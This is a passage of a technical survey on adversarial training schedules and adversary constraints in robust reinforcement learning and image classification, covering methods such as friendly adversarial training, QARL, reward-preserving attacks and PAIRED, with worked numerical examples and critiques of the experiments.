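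Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that the most damaging attack is often the wrong one to train on. An attack that runs all its steps can push an image far past the boundary between two categories, so that it lands among ordinary images of the other category. The classifier then has to give different labels to examples it represents similarly. They illustrated this with a small network and two CIFAR-10 categories. The categories overlapped heavily in the network's internal representation after a 20-step attack, but stayed mostly apart when the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

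Their method, friendly adversarial training, uses the mildest attack that still causes a confident mistake:

$$\min_{x'\in\mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)}\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)-\min_{c}\mathcal{L}(f(x'),c)\ \ge\ \rho$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its label, and $c$ runs over all categories. The condition requires the classifier to favor some wrong category over the right one by at least $\rho$. In practice, the trainer stops the attack when the classifier makes a mistake, or a fixed number of steps later. If no attack succeeds within the permitted steps, training uses the last one tried.

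This makes the attacks grow stronger without a preset schedule. Early in training, a step or two is enough to fool the classifier. As the classifier improves, the attack needs more steps, so the training examples become harder.

Zhang and colleagues reported better clean accuracy than standard adversarial training, with similar robustness and less computation. They concluded that robustness need not reduce accuracy, but the gaps in Bunzel's comparison suggest that it still does. The idea of training on hard examples but not the hardest has held up better, and it also appears in the choice of attacks for language models.

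### Why a plain ramp failed on video games

Almost all the remaining evidence comes from simulated robots and video games, so it is uncertain how well it carries over to physical machines. Gradual pressure is riskier in reinforcement learning than in image classification because a learner's behavior determines what it experiences next, and a bad stretch of training can ruin the policy that all later training builds on.

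Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, trained agents to play Atari games while an adversary altered the pixels they saw. The simplest schedule raised the limit on how much each pixel could change by 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, after each round of 4.5 million frames. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the resulting agent scored 21 without an attack but −21 when the limit was 20, so it had gained no robustness to strong attacks.

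The plain ramp trains once at each level and carries forward whatever results. Wu and Vorobeychik found this kind of training unstable, so a round can easily end with a damaged policy, and the next and harder round then starts from the damage. Their remedy is to train several times at each level, always starting from the best model so far, and to keep the run with the highest score:

$$V=R_{0}+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\epsilon_i}+R_{\epsilon_{i-1}}\right)$$

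$R_0$ is the reward without an attack, and the other two terms are the rewards under attack at the current and previous limits. $R_0$ counts as much as the two attacked rewards combined. Suppose one Pong agent scores 21 without an attack and 10 and 14 under attack, while another scores 12 without an attack and 18 in both tests under attack. The first gets 21 + 12 = 33 and the second gets 12 + 18 = 30, so the trainer keeps the first, although it is less robust. Wu and Vorobeychik consider this weighting crucial because models with high $R_0$ tended to be more stable in later rounds.

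They also let the trainer skip levels. If a model's ordinary reward is high enough, the trainer tests it against stronger attacks and goes straight to the first level the model can't yet handle. The table gives each agent's reward without an attack, then under the strongest attack tested.

| Game (pixel limit in test) | Constant attack | Plain ramp | Best of several runs | Best of several runs, with skipping |
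|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (25) | 20.8 / −21.0 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 20.9 |
| Freeway (20) | 32.4 / 0.0 | 32.8 / 0.0 | 34.0 / 17.4 | 34.0 / 20.8 |
| BankHeist (15) | 1,271 / 0 | 1,311 / 0 | 1,286 / 251 | 1,308 / 587 |

Agents given ordinary training scored 21.0, 33.9 and 1,326 on these games without an attack, so none of the schedules reduced ordinary performance much. The schedules differed mainly in whether the agent became robust at all. Skipping levels also roughly halved the training, from 213 rounds to about 105 across the four games tested, and often improved the results, perhaps because the agent had less time to overfit to small attacks.

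The comparison favors the new method because the plain ramp started from an ordinary agent, whereas the other two schedules started from one that already withstood a limit of 3. The new method also used far more computation because it repeats runs, and Pong took 66 rounds when the trainer didn't skip levels. Training on two other games with a different learning algorithm was stable enough for one run per level, so repeating runs seems to be a remedy for instability, and not every trainer will need it.

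Wu and Vorobeychik left out another game, CoinRun, because a policy that always took the same action scored about as well as an existing robust agent, however strong the attack. A test there could not distinguish an agent that copes with a corrupted screen from one that ignores the screen.

### An adversary that starts out random

Reddi and colleagues schedule the adversary's skill instead of its force. Their method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), gradually shrinks the adversary's bonus for randomness, so that it moves from random to what they call rational play. They call the weight on the bonus the temperature, $\tau$. In state $s$, the adversary picks action $a$ with a probability proportional to

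$$\exp\left(-\frac{J(s,a)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $J(s,a)$ is the return that the learner can expect after that action. Suppose that one shove would leave the learner with a return of 10 and another would leave it with 12. At a temperature of 20, the adversary picks the more damaging shove 52% of the time. At a temperature of 1 it does so 88% of the time, and at 0.2 almost always.

The trainer draws several temperatures from a distribution $p_\omega$ and trains both players at each one. It then moves the distribution towards a target, $p_{\text{target}}$, that lies close to zero:

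$$\min_{\omega}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\text{target}}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\omega}[J(\tau)]\ge\xi\quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\omega'}\right)\le\delta$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two probability distributions differ. $J(\tau)$ is the learner's return against an adversary at temperature $\tau$, and $p_{\omega'}$ is the distribution before the update. The trainer makes the adversary as rational as possible while keeping the learner's average return at or above $\xi$ and moving the distribution by at most $\delta$ per update.

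Reddi and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.5. Under their settings, the first update can lower the average temperature from 0.050 to about 0.043, toward a target of 0.001. For a one-legged hopper, they set the floor on return at 5, because a lower return indicates a catastrophically poor policy. During training, the temperature fell while the hopper's return was above 5 and rose or stayed level while the return was below 5.

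The floor protects against collapse but not over-caution, because it applies only to the return under attack. The walking robot from the earlier example collects 400 points when an adversary shoves it, and a standing robot collects 1,000. With a floor of 500, the trainer would weaken the adversary whenever the robot walked and fell, and strengthen the adversary once the robot learned to stand still. To discourage standing, the trainer would also need a floor on the return without an adversary. Wu and Vorobeychik do something similar by including ordinary reward in the score they use to choose which model to keep. The floor also applies to the whole task, whereas Schott and colleagues limit the adversary separately in each state.

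### Comparing schedules on 15 control problems

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with four other adversarial methods on their 15 simulated control problems, using deliberately strong forces. One was RARL, the constant adversary of Pinto and colleagues. Another, MixedNE-LD, also applies constant pressure but adds noise to the learning updates to help them escape poor solutions.

The other two methods increase the adversary's maximum force. The hand-set ramp, published in 2022, keeps this limit at zero for the first 40 of 200 training iterations, raises it linearly until iteration 160, and then holds it at full strength. The automatic ramp starts with a limit near zero and raises it using the same kind of constrained update as QARL, with the same floor. The table shows each method's average change relative to training with no adversary.

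| Method | Pressure during training | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QARL | From random to rational, adjusted to the learner | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | Constant | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Automatic ramp on force | From weak to strong, adjusted to the learner | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| MixedNE-LD | Constant, with noisy updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Hand-set ramp on force | From weak to strong, on a timetable | −18.0% | +11.7% |

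Gradually increasing the force reduced performance more than RARL's constant pressure did, by 9 percentage points under one schedule and about 12 under the other. The automatic ramp also left the learner slightly less robust than ordinary training did. Starting with weak attacks is therefore not enough to protect ordinary performance, even when the trainer adjusts the increase to the learner's results.

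It is not entirely clear what the performance column measures. Reddi and colleagues describe the rivals' losses as losses of nominal performance, meaning performance without an adversary, but their main performance plots use a new adversary trained to defeat the finished learner. Depending on which the column measures, the ramps did worse than constant pressure either without an adversary or under attack. Robustness here means performance with a changed mass or friction and no adversary.

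The table doesn't show that constant pressure is safer in general either, because MixedNE-LD lost nearly as much as the hand-set ramp. The hand-set ramp also used a different kind of adversary, which acts through the learner's own controls and computes each attack afresh instead of learning a policy. The automatic ramp is the closest comparison with QARL, because the two differ mainly in whether the schedule changes the adversary's force or its skill.

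One possible explanation is that random pushes at full force give the learner varied experience without making the task impossible, since few of them come at the worst moment. A weak but skilled adversary targets a few weaknesses and leaves the learner unprepared for large forces. The experiments don't test this directly.

In a maze experiment, a four-legged robot had to cross an area where the adversary could blow wind at it. With constant pressure, training settled on a poor policy. With QARL, the robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move forward with the others. It could still reach the goal in wind four times as strong as in training. Of the other methods, only the automatic ramp also managed this, and only sometimes.

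### The same number of attacks at different times

A trainer can also start with rare attacks and make them more frequent. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) compared two ways of doing this on three simulated robots. The robots first learned to walk from recorded expert data, then continued training while an adversary distorted the commands to their joints, as a faulty motor might.

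One schedule raised the attack probability $q$ by the same amount at each update. The other adjusted it according to the change in the robot's score:

$$q_n=q_{n-1}+\eta\left(\bar R_n-\bar R_{n-1}\right)$$

$\bar R_n$ is a running average of the score at test $n$, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the schedule reacts. Adding up the updates gives $q_n=q_0+\eta(\bar R_n-\bar R_0)$, as long as $q$ stays between 0 and 1. The attack probability therefore depends only on how far the average score has risen since the start, and it falls whenever that average falls. The trainer measures the score at the current attack probability, so while attacks are rare the score mostly reflects ordinary performance, and a robot that starts to lose its normal walk will soon face fewer attacks.

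Ayabe and colleagues set the steady increase so that both schedules had the same average attack probability over training. The table shows scores after 3 million steps, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Robot | Steady increase: no attack / attacked | Adjusted to the score: no attack / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 76.5 / 79.1 | 97.5 / 81.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 88.7 / 76.4 | 93.0 / 75.1 |
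| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 123.7 / 117.7 | 130.8 / 118.5 |

Robustness was about the same, but the steady increase reduced ordinary performance more on all three robots. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the store of recent experience from which the robot learns. As attacks become more frequent, experience under attack fills the store, and the robot gets less practice at walking normally. Cai and colleagues explain forgetting in a similar way, and both remedies keep easier cases in the training mix.

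The hopper shows the largest difference, but it is also the least reliable. With the adjusted schedule, the hopper's ordinary score fell from 100.2 after 1 million steps to 75.0 after 2 million, then went back up to 97.5. At 2 million steps, the steady increase scored higher, at 86.8. The differences for the other two robots are smaller but are in the same direction at both 2 and 3 million steps.

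The hopper results also show why the comparison needs a model trained for just as long without an adversary. Most of the hopper's loss in score came from the additional training. It scored 111.1 before that training, 88.5 after 1 million steps with no attacks, and 84.3 after 1 million steps with a fixed attack probability of 50%, so only about 4 points separate the attacked hopper from the unattacked one.

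### How large each increase should be

Schedules that move in stages also need a step size. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* compares steps of 0.25, 1.0 and 2.0 on a simulated drone that has to avoid moving obstacles. The researchers raised the strength of false sensor readings from 2.0 to 5.0 during training. After each increase, they adjusted the drone's value function to keep its prediction errors close to those of the previous stage. They then tested each policy with eight obstacles and a kind of false position signal not used in training.

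Steps of 0.25 gave the highest and steadiest rewards. The trainers attribute the poorer results with steps of 1.0 and 2.0 to excessive conservatism, but lost skill could also explain the lower reward under attack.

The drones trained with smaller steps may also have had an unfair advantage because they got more training. Going from 2.0 to 5.0 takes 13 stages in steps of 0.25, four in steps of 1.0, and two in steps of 2.0. The published procedure gives every stage a set number of episodes. Unless the trainers compensated, the drone with steps of 0.25 had over three times as much additional training as the drone with steps of 1.0, and over six times as much as the drone with steps of 2.0. A fair test would give every drone the same total number of episodes.

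Small increases in attack strength are not always best, and the size of an increase seems to matter less than whether the learner can cope with the next level. Reddi and colleagues found that QARL produced less robust agents when the limit on each update was too low or too high. A low limit left the adversary too random at the end of training, while a high limit changed its behavior too abruptly for the learner to adapt. Wu and Vorobeychik's trainer let agents skip levels after checking that they could already handle them, and the agents often did better as a result.

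The trainer must also decide when to stop strengthening the attacks. The drone's trainers increased the strength to 5.0 but kept the policy they had at 4.0, which had the lowest median number of conflicts with obstacles under the false position signal.

### Aiming for a fixed win rate

The trainer can also choose how often the adversary should win and adjust the difficulty in both directions to match. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* applies this to a simulated drone that a robotic arm on a ship has to catch in the wind. Its target is for the adversary to win 30% of episodes. After each batch of episodes, the trainer updates the turbulence strength $\sigma$ from the adversary's win rate $R_{\text{adv}}$:

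$$\sigma_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\min(1.05\,\sigma_t,\ \sigma_{\max}) & \text{if } R_{\text{adv}}<20\%\\[2pt] \max(0.95\,\sigma_t,\ \sigma_{\min}) & \text{if } R_{\text{adv}}>40\%\\[2pt] \sigma_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The limits $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ depend on the stage of training and keep the weather physically plausible. The following example starts at a turbulence of 4.00, uses invented win rates, and assumes the limits don't apply.

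| Batch | Adversary's win rate | Change | Turbulence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | +5% | 4.20 |
| 2 | 16% | +5% | 4.41 |
| 3 | 28% | None | 4.41 |
| 4 | 45% | −5% | 4.19 |
| 5 | 35% | None | 4.19 |

The gap between 20% and 40% keeps the trainer from reacting to chance. If the true win rate is 30%, chance typically shifts the measured rate in a batch of 512 episodes by only about 2 percentage points, so a result outside the gap almost certainly reflects a real change. Because each step is only 5%, raising turbulence from 4 (sea state 4) to 7 (sea state 5) takes at least 12 batches.

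A second rule advances the drone and arm to the next stage when their average success rate passes 60% and moves them back when it falls below 30%. The two rules are compatible because an adversary that wins 30% of episodes leaves a success rate of 70%, which is enough to advance.

The adversary's win rate probably did not stay near its 30% target. Training ended with a success rate of 90.8%, so if every failure counts as a win for the adversary, it was winning only about 9% of episodes. At that rate, the rule raises the turbulence after every batch until it reaches the maximum, so the maximum probably set the pressure by the end, rather than the target. The rule controls only the random turbulence. The adversary separately steers the wind, up to a speed limit for each stage, and can keep improving while the turbulence stays the same.

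Over ten training runs each, the adversarially trained drone and arm and a pair trained in random wind had similar success rates in the sea states used for training. The adversarially trained pair did better in rougher seas that neither pair had trained in.

| Sea state | Adversary and two-way rule | Random wind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no wind) | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 94.3% |
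| 7 (not in training) | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| 8 (not in training) | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| 10 (not in training) | 60.0% | 45.9% |

The adversarially trained drone was more cautious. It took two to three seconds longer to land and ran out of time slightly more often, though in fewer than 3% of episodes. But its crash rate was about 14 percentage points lower in sea states 8 and 10. Its success rate without wind was no worse, so the caution slowed its landings without reducing how many it completed. A few extra seconds matter little at the end of a flight, though they would matter more if the battery were nearly empty.

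The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the win-rate rule, because the drone trained in random wind had neither that rule nor a learned adversary. Separating their effects would require a third group of drones, trained against the same learned adversary but with a fixed level of turbulence at each stage.

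## How can an adversary be limited so that the task stays achievable?

At any given point in training, most schedules set the same limit on the adversary at every step of the task. This works badly in tasks with many steps, because the same disturbance can be harmless at one step and disastrous at another.

In an invented example, a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal, with no discounting or time limit. It has to cross a bridge ten cells long and one cell wide, then an open field. At each step, the adversary can push it one cell sideways with up to 20% probability. In the field, the robot walks back and loses no points. On the bridge, a push ends the episode with no points, so the robot gets across only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the time. If the trainer lowers the limit to 1%, the robot gets across about 90% of the time, but in the field the adversary pushes it only about once every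 hundred steps, so it gets little practice at recovering.

Schott and colleagues' bridge example also applies to false sensor readings. In open areas, a robot can recover even when an adversary removes nearly all the information it receives, but on the bridge it can't.

### Adversaries that choose afresh in every state

Planning methods describe an environment by its transition probabilities, the chances of each next state after each action. The attack budget is then the set of transition probabilities the adversary may choose from, called an uncertainty set. In a rectangular set, the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in others. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) distinguishes s-rectangular sets, where the adversary chooses independently in each state, from sa-rectangular sets, where it chooses independently for each pair of state and action.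 An adversary that picks a new force at every step, like that of Pinto and colleagues, effectively has the freedom of an sa-rectangular set.

Rectangular sets are popular because a planner can work on one state at a time. With an sa-rectangular set, the best worst-case return $v(s)$ from state $s$ satisfies

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right],$$

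where $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ holds the permitted distributions over the next state $s'$. For general sets, this shortcut fails. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can then be NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient algorithm handles every case.

The drawback is that a rectangular adversary can combine conditions that never occur together. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. The adversary can change both completely from one moment to the next, so the policy trains on a pendulum that could not exist.

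An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to over-caution. A robot of unknown weight can earn 10 points by crossing thin ice and then a windy ridge. A light robot crosses the ice 90% of the time and the ridge 50% of the time, while a heavy robot crosses the ice 50% of the time and the ridge 90% of the time. At either weight, the robot has a 45% chance of completing both crossings, so its expected score is 4.5 points. A rectangular adversary can make the robot heavy on the ice and light on the ridge, which cuts its chance to 25% and its expected score to 2.5 points. If a safe alternative is worth 4 points, the planner chooses it, even though attempting the crossing has a higher expected score at either weight.

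An adversary that can react to the learner's action is stronger still. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a business ordering stock. An sa-rectangular adversary can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, whereas an s-rectangular adversary must set demand without using the order size. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, s-rectangular sets generally produce less conservative policies.

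Linking the adversary's choices across states doesn't always reduce caution. Grand-Clément analyzes sets in which a few shared factors determine all the transitions, so changing one factor affects many states. If rewards don't depend on the next state, each policy's worst-case return is the same as if the adversary could choose separately for every state and action, because the same factor values are worst everywhere. Linking reduces caution when a disturbance that hurts the robot in one place helps it in another, as extra weight does on the ice and the ridge.

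### Attacks that preserve part of the return

Schott and colleagues limit how much harm an attack can do in each state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the best return achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is $Q_{\text{ord}}$ with no attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ under the worst attack in the budget, and $Q_{\xi}$ under a particular attack $\xi$. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if, for every state and action,

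$$Q_{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[Q_{\text{ord}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right].$$

At $\alpha=0$, the adversary can use its whole budget. At $\alpha=1$, it can't lower the best achievable return at all.

Suppose the trainer sets $\alpha$ to 0.6 in the bridge example. At the start of the bridge, the ordinary return is 10 and the worst-case return is 1.1, so an attack must leave a return of at least 6.4 achievable. An adversary that pushes with the same probability in every cell of the bridge can therefore push at most about 4% of the time. In the field, the ordinary and worst-case returns are both 10, so it can push the full 20% of the time.

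Blending the two environments would not give the same protection. With a mixture of 60% ordinary and 40% worst-case transition probabilities, the robot has an 8% chance of being pushed at each of the ten cells. It therefore crosses the bridge only 43% of the time, and its expected score is 4.3 points.

This limit leads to the rule for switching to a safer action that the first section gave in rough form. If the risky action's ordinary return is higher by $L$ and the safe action's worst-case return is higher by $G$, the exact rule is to switch when

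$$G>\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}L+\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{risky}}-\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}}{1-\alpha}.$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which an action's return under attack exceeds the minimum the definition guarantees. Schott and colleagues write this correction term with the opposite sign, but their derivation gives the version above. The correction shrinks as the attack budget shrinks.

For the delivery robot choosing between two routes, the direct route returns 10 or 0 and the detour always returns 6, so $L$ is 4 and $G$ is 6. Ignoring the correction, the robot takes the detour only if $6>4\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or $\alpha<0.6$. Comparing the returns directly gives the same threshold, because the limited adversary leaves the direct route worth $10\alpha$ and the detour is worth 6.

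The trainer still has to choose the overall budget carefully. If it is so large that the worst attack reduces every action to the same minimum return, $G$ is zero for every pair of actions. Schott and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy remains optimal in that case. A learner can then get better at recovering from disturbances but has no reason to prefer safer routes.

Their gridworld uses a fairly large budget that stops short of that extreme. A robot gets 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for entering any of several cells that end the episode. Ignoring a very slight discount, a robot that reaches the goal with probability $c$ and otherwise enters one of those cells expects $2c-1$ points. If it can stay away safely and get 0, the trip is worthwhile only when $c$ is above 50%. As the first section described, the standard robust planner stays away, while the planner facing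 an adversary restricted with $\alpha=0.3$ makes the trip. Both planners are given the exact ordinary transition probabilities, and the procedure that finds the permitted attack strengths can settle on a solution that is only locally stable.

### Learning how strong an attack can be

In larger tasks, nobody can compute these returns exactly, so Schott and colleagues estimate them. An existing attack method picks the direction of each disturbance, and a separate procedure picks its magnitude:

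1. A critic, which is a neural network that predicts returns, estimates the return for each possible magnitude of the current attack, assuming that later attacks respect the limit.
2. A second critic estimates the returns with no attacks and with constant attacks at full strength. These two estimates give the minimum return that the attack has to leave.
3. The trainer tests 40 magnitudes, each 25% smaller than the one before, and finds the largest whose predicted return meets the minimum.
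4. The trainer draws the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution that has a 1% chance of exceeding that value.

With that distribution, the average magnitude is only about 22% of the maximum allowed. The wide range of magnitudes also gives the critics the data they need.

The definition refers to the best policy against each attack, which is unknown during training. Schott and colleagues use a reference policy instead, a copy of the learner that lags behind it. After each training cycle, the copy's parameters $\tilde\theta$ move a tenth of the way toward the learner's parameters $\theta$:

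$$\tilde\theta\leftarrow 0.9\,\tilde\theta+0.1\,\theta.$$

The lag gives the critics a slowly changing target. They still have to keep training, because outdated estimates can reduce the attacks to nothing or raise them to full strength, and the learner may then lose its robustness or even its ordinary skill.

Using a reference policy weakens the protection against over-caution. The standing robot from the first section collects 1,000 points with or without shoves. If it were the reference policy, the estimated gap would be zero and the adversary could use any shove in the budget. The exact definition uses the 2,000 points available from walking as the ordinary return, so the limit would still restrict the adversary. Starting from a learner that already performs well, as Schott and colleagues do, makes this problem less likely.

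### Results on the half-cheetah

In their main experiment, Schott and colleagues started with a simulated half-cheetah that had trained for 20 million steps without an adversary. It then trained for another 30 million while the adversary altered its sensor readings in the direction expected to lower its return most. The researchers ran each setting three times and compared their method with attacks of constant magnitude and of uniformly random magnitude.

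Learners with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across the range of attack strengths, and 0.6 was best. (The match with the threshold for the two routes is a coincidence.) Learners trained on constant attacks coped with the magnitude they had trained on but not with much weaker or stronger attacks. Learners trained on random magnitudes were more broadly robust, but they scored below the $\alpha=0.6$ learner with no attack and at every attack strength tested. When the researchers changed how the adversary chose its direction, learners tuned to a particular attack strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength, but then did worse with no attack or under stronger attacks.

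Three runs on one simulated body are limited evidence. The experiment also used only sensor attacks and left attacks on the physical dynamics for future work, so it didn't test pushes like those on the bridge.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting the magnitude to each state. The $\alpha$ learners trained against mostly weak attacks and a few strong ones, whereas the learners with random magnitudes trained against all strengths equally often. A better control would use the $\alpha$ learners' mix of magnitudes but assign them to states at random.

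### Limiting how quickly conditions change

Zouitine and colleagues address the impossible pendulum by limiting how far the adversary can change the physical conditions at each step. If $\psi_t$ is the list of physical parameters at time $t$, such as mass and length, the rule is

$$\lVert\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\rVert\le L,$$

where $L$ is the largest change allowed. In training, they scaled three parameters to run from 0 to 1 and set $L$ to 0.001, so moving one parameter across its whole range takes at least 1,000 steps.

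They added this limit to RARL, Pinto and colleagues' method, and to M2TD3, which searches for the most damaging physical parameters. They ran each method ten times on each of five simulated bodies. In the table, ordinary training scores 0 and unmodified M2TD3 scores 1.

| Training method | Worst case, slowly changing conditions | Worst case, fixed conditions | Average, fixed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
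| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with time limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 with time limit, learner sees the parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| RARL with time limit | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Random variation, no adversary | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

The last column averages over 1,000 combinations of parameters and is the closest of the three to ordinary performance. Without the time limit, both adversarial methods scored below random variation in this column. The time limit raised M2TD3 well above random variation and RARL to nearly the same level.

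The first column favors the time-limited methods because the test adversary obeys the same limit as in training. The overall averages also don't show a loss on the ant. In the ant's worst fixed conditions, M2TD3 scored −0.06 with the time limit, no better than ordinary training, and 1.00 without it.

This method requires the trainer to know which physical quantities vary and how quickly. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) applies a similar idea to attacks on sensor readings and actions, limiting both the size of each attack and how it changes over time. Neither limit guarantees that a robot can cross a bridge, because a strong, steady wind could still block it.

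### Penalties and rare attacks

A trainer can also penalize the adversary for the force it uses, as Long and colleagues do. Schott and colleagues describe SC-RARL, an earlier method of this kind from 2018 that is meant to keep training from collapsing. The trainer has to decide how much lost return justifies a given force. A penalty can also concentrate attacks in the wrong place. If the adversary loses 1 point for each push, it has no reason to push in the field, where the robot loses nothing. The robot can lose nearly 10 points from a push on the bridge, so the adversary pushes only there.

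Limiting the number of attacks has the same weakness. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) limits the adversary to a few time steps per episode. The adversary attacks when the learner most strongly prefers one action, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024). These attacks are meant to be efficient and hard to notice. If a push is certain to succeed, one is enough to knock the robot off the bridge.

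Another option is to limit how many states can depart from their expected conditions, as in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012). If each of 100 states has an independent 5% chance of departing, there is about a 99% chance that no more than ten will. A planner can then prepare for departures in the worst ten states instead of all 100. The trainer needs a good estimate of how common departures are to set this limit. Even with a good estimate, the worst ten may all be on the bridge.

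### Staying close to a reference model

Distributional limits start from a reference model of the environment, which the trainer estimates from data or takes from a simulator. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the common version, in which the adversary can choose any transition probabilities within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the reference. That distance depends on how much probability the adversary moves and how far.

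The trainer has to know roughly how wrong the reference model could be. Even a good estimate of that error doesn't measure danger, because a 10% chance of a one-cell push is the same distance from the reference in the field as on the bridge, where it is more dangerous. Keeping the bridge passable requires a smaller limit there, so the trainer also has to know which states are critical. Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning, a 2019 method that the survey covers, limits the expected distance instead, so an adversary could still concentrate its changes on the bridge if it made few elsewhere.

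Wasserstein limits can also let the adversary exaggerate rare disasters. Raising the probability of a disaster from 0.1% to 5% moves 4.9 percentage points, the same as raising the probability of a common event from 50% to 54.9%. If the distances between outcomes are equal, both changes have the same Wasserstein distance from the reference distribution, although the first makes the disaster 50 times as likely. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) therefore adds Kullback–Leibler divergence to the measure. The divergence of the new distribution from the reference is about 30 times as large for the rare disaster as for the common event. How well this restrains the adversary depends on how accurately the reference model estimates the chance of a disaster, and rare events are the hardest to estimate from data.

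| Restraint | What the trainer has to know | Effect on a bridge the robot has to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving a share of the return | Returns with and without attacks in each state, and a sensible overall budget | Attacks weaken there |
| Penalty on attack size | How much lost return justifies a given force | Attacks may concentrate there |
| Limit on the rate of change | Which conditions vary, and how quickly | A steady disturbance can still block it |
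| Limit on the number of attacks | How often disturbances occur | One well-timed push can be enough |
| Distance from a reference model | How wrong the model may be | Attacks stay as strong there, unless the trainer sets a lower limit |

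## Can an adversary be rewarded for making tasks that are hard but solvable?

A trainer can change what an adversary is rewarded for instead of limiting what it may do. Researchers have taken this idea furthest in unsupervised environment design, where the adversary builds whole tasks for the learner, such as mazes or race tracks. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues set out the problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as a grid where the walls, the goal and the starting point can go anywhere. Each complete choice of those features is a level, and the adversary decides which levels the learner trains on.

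Domain randomization, which picks levels at random, needs no adversary, but randomly placed blocks seldom form anything like a maze. An adversary rewarded when the learner fails can most reliably earn that reward by walling off the goal, but the learner gains nothing from an unsolvable maze.

### Three mazes

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), adds a second agent that trains on the same levels as the learner. The adversary's reward is the second agent's return minus the learner's:

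$$\text{Regret}(\theta)\approx U_\theta(\pi_2)-U_\theta(\pi_1)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $\pi_1$ is the learner's policy, $\pi_2$ is the second agent's, and $U_\theta$ is the return on that level. The difference estimates regret, the gap between the best return achievable on a level and the return the learner gets.

In this invented example, an agent gets a reward of 0 if it fails to reach the goal and up to 1 if it succeeds, with more for a faster route.

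| Maze | Second agent's return | Learner's return | Adversary's reward, if paid for failure | Adversary's reward, if paid for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The learner averages 0.3 in the hard maze because it reaches the goal in three of eight attempts and scores 0.8 each time it does. An adversary rewarded for the learner's failure does best with the impossible maze, while one rewarded for regret gets a reward only from the hard maze. Once the learner also averages 0.8 there, the regret is zero and the adversary has to build a different maze to be rewarded.

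The next maze need not be much harder, because agents earn more for quick solutions. Suppose the learner earns nothing in two mazes, while the second agent earns 0.9 in the shorter one and 0.7 in the longer one. The shorter maze has more regret, so the adversary builds it first. Difficulty then rises with the learner's ability without a hand-written schedule.

During training, both agents attempt each level several times, and PAIRED subtracts the learner's average return from the second agent's best. That estimate can be well above zero even when the agents are equally good. If each reaches the goal in half its attempts and gets a return of 0.8 when it does, the second agent's best return will almost certainly be 0.8 and the learner's average will be about 0.4. PAIRED therefore also favors levels that both agents solve only some of the time.

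### What PAIRED achieved

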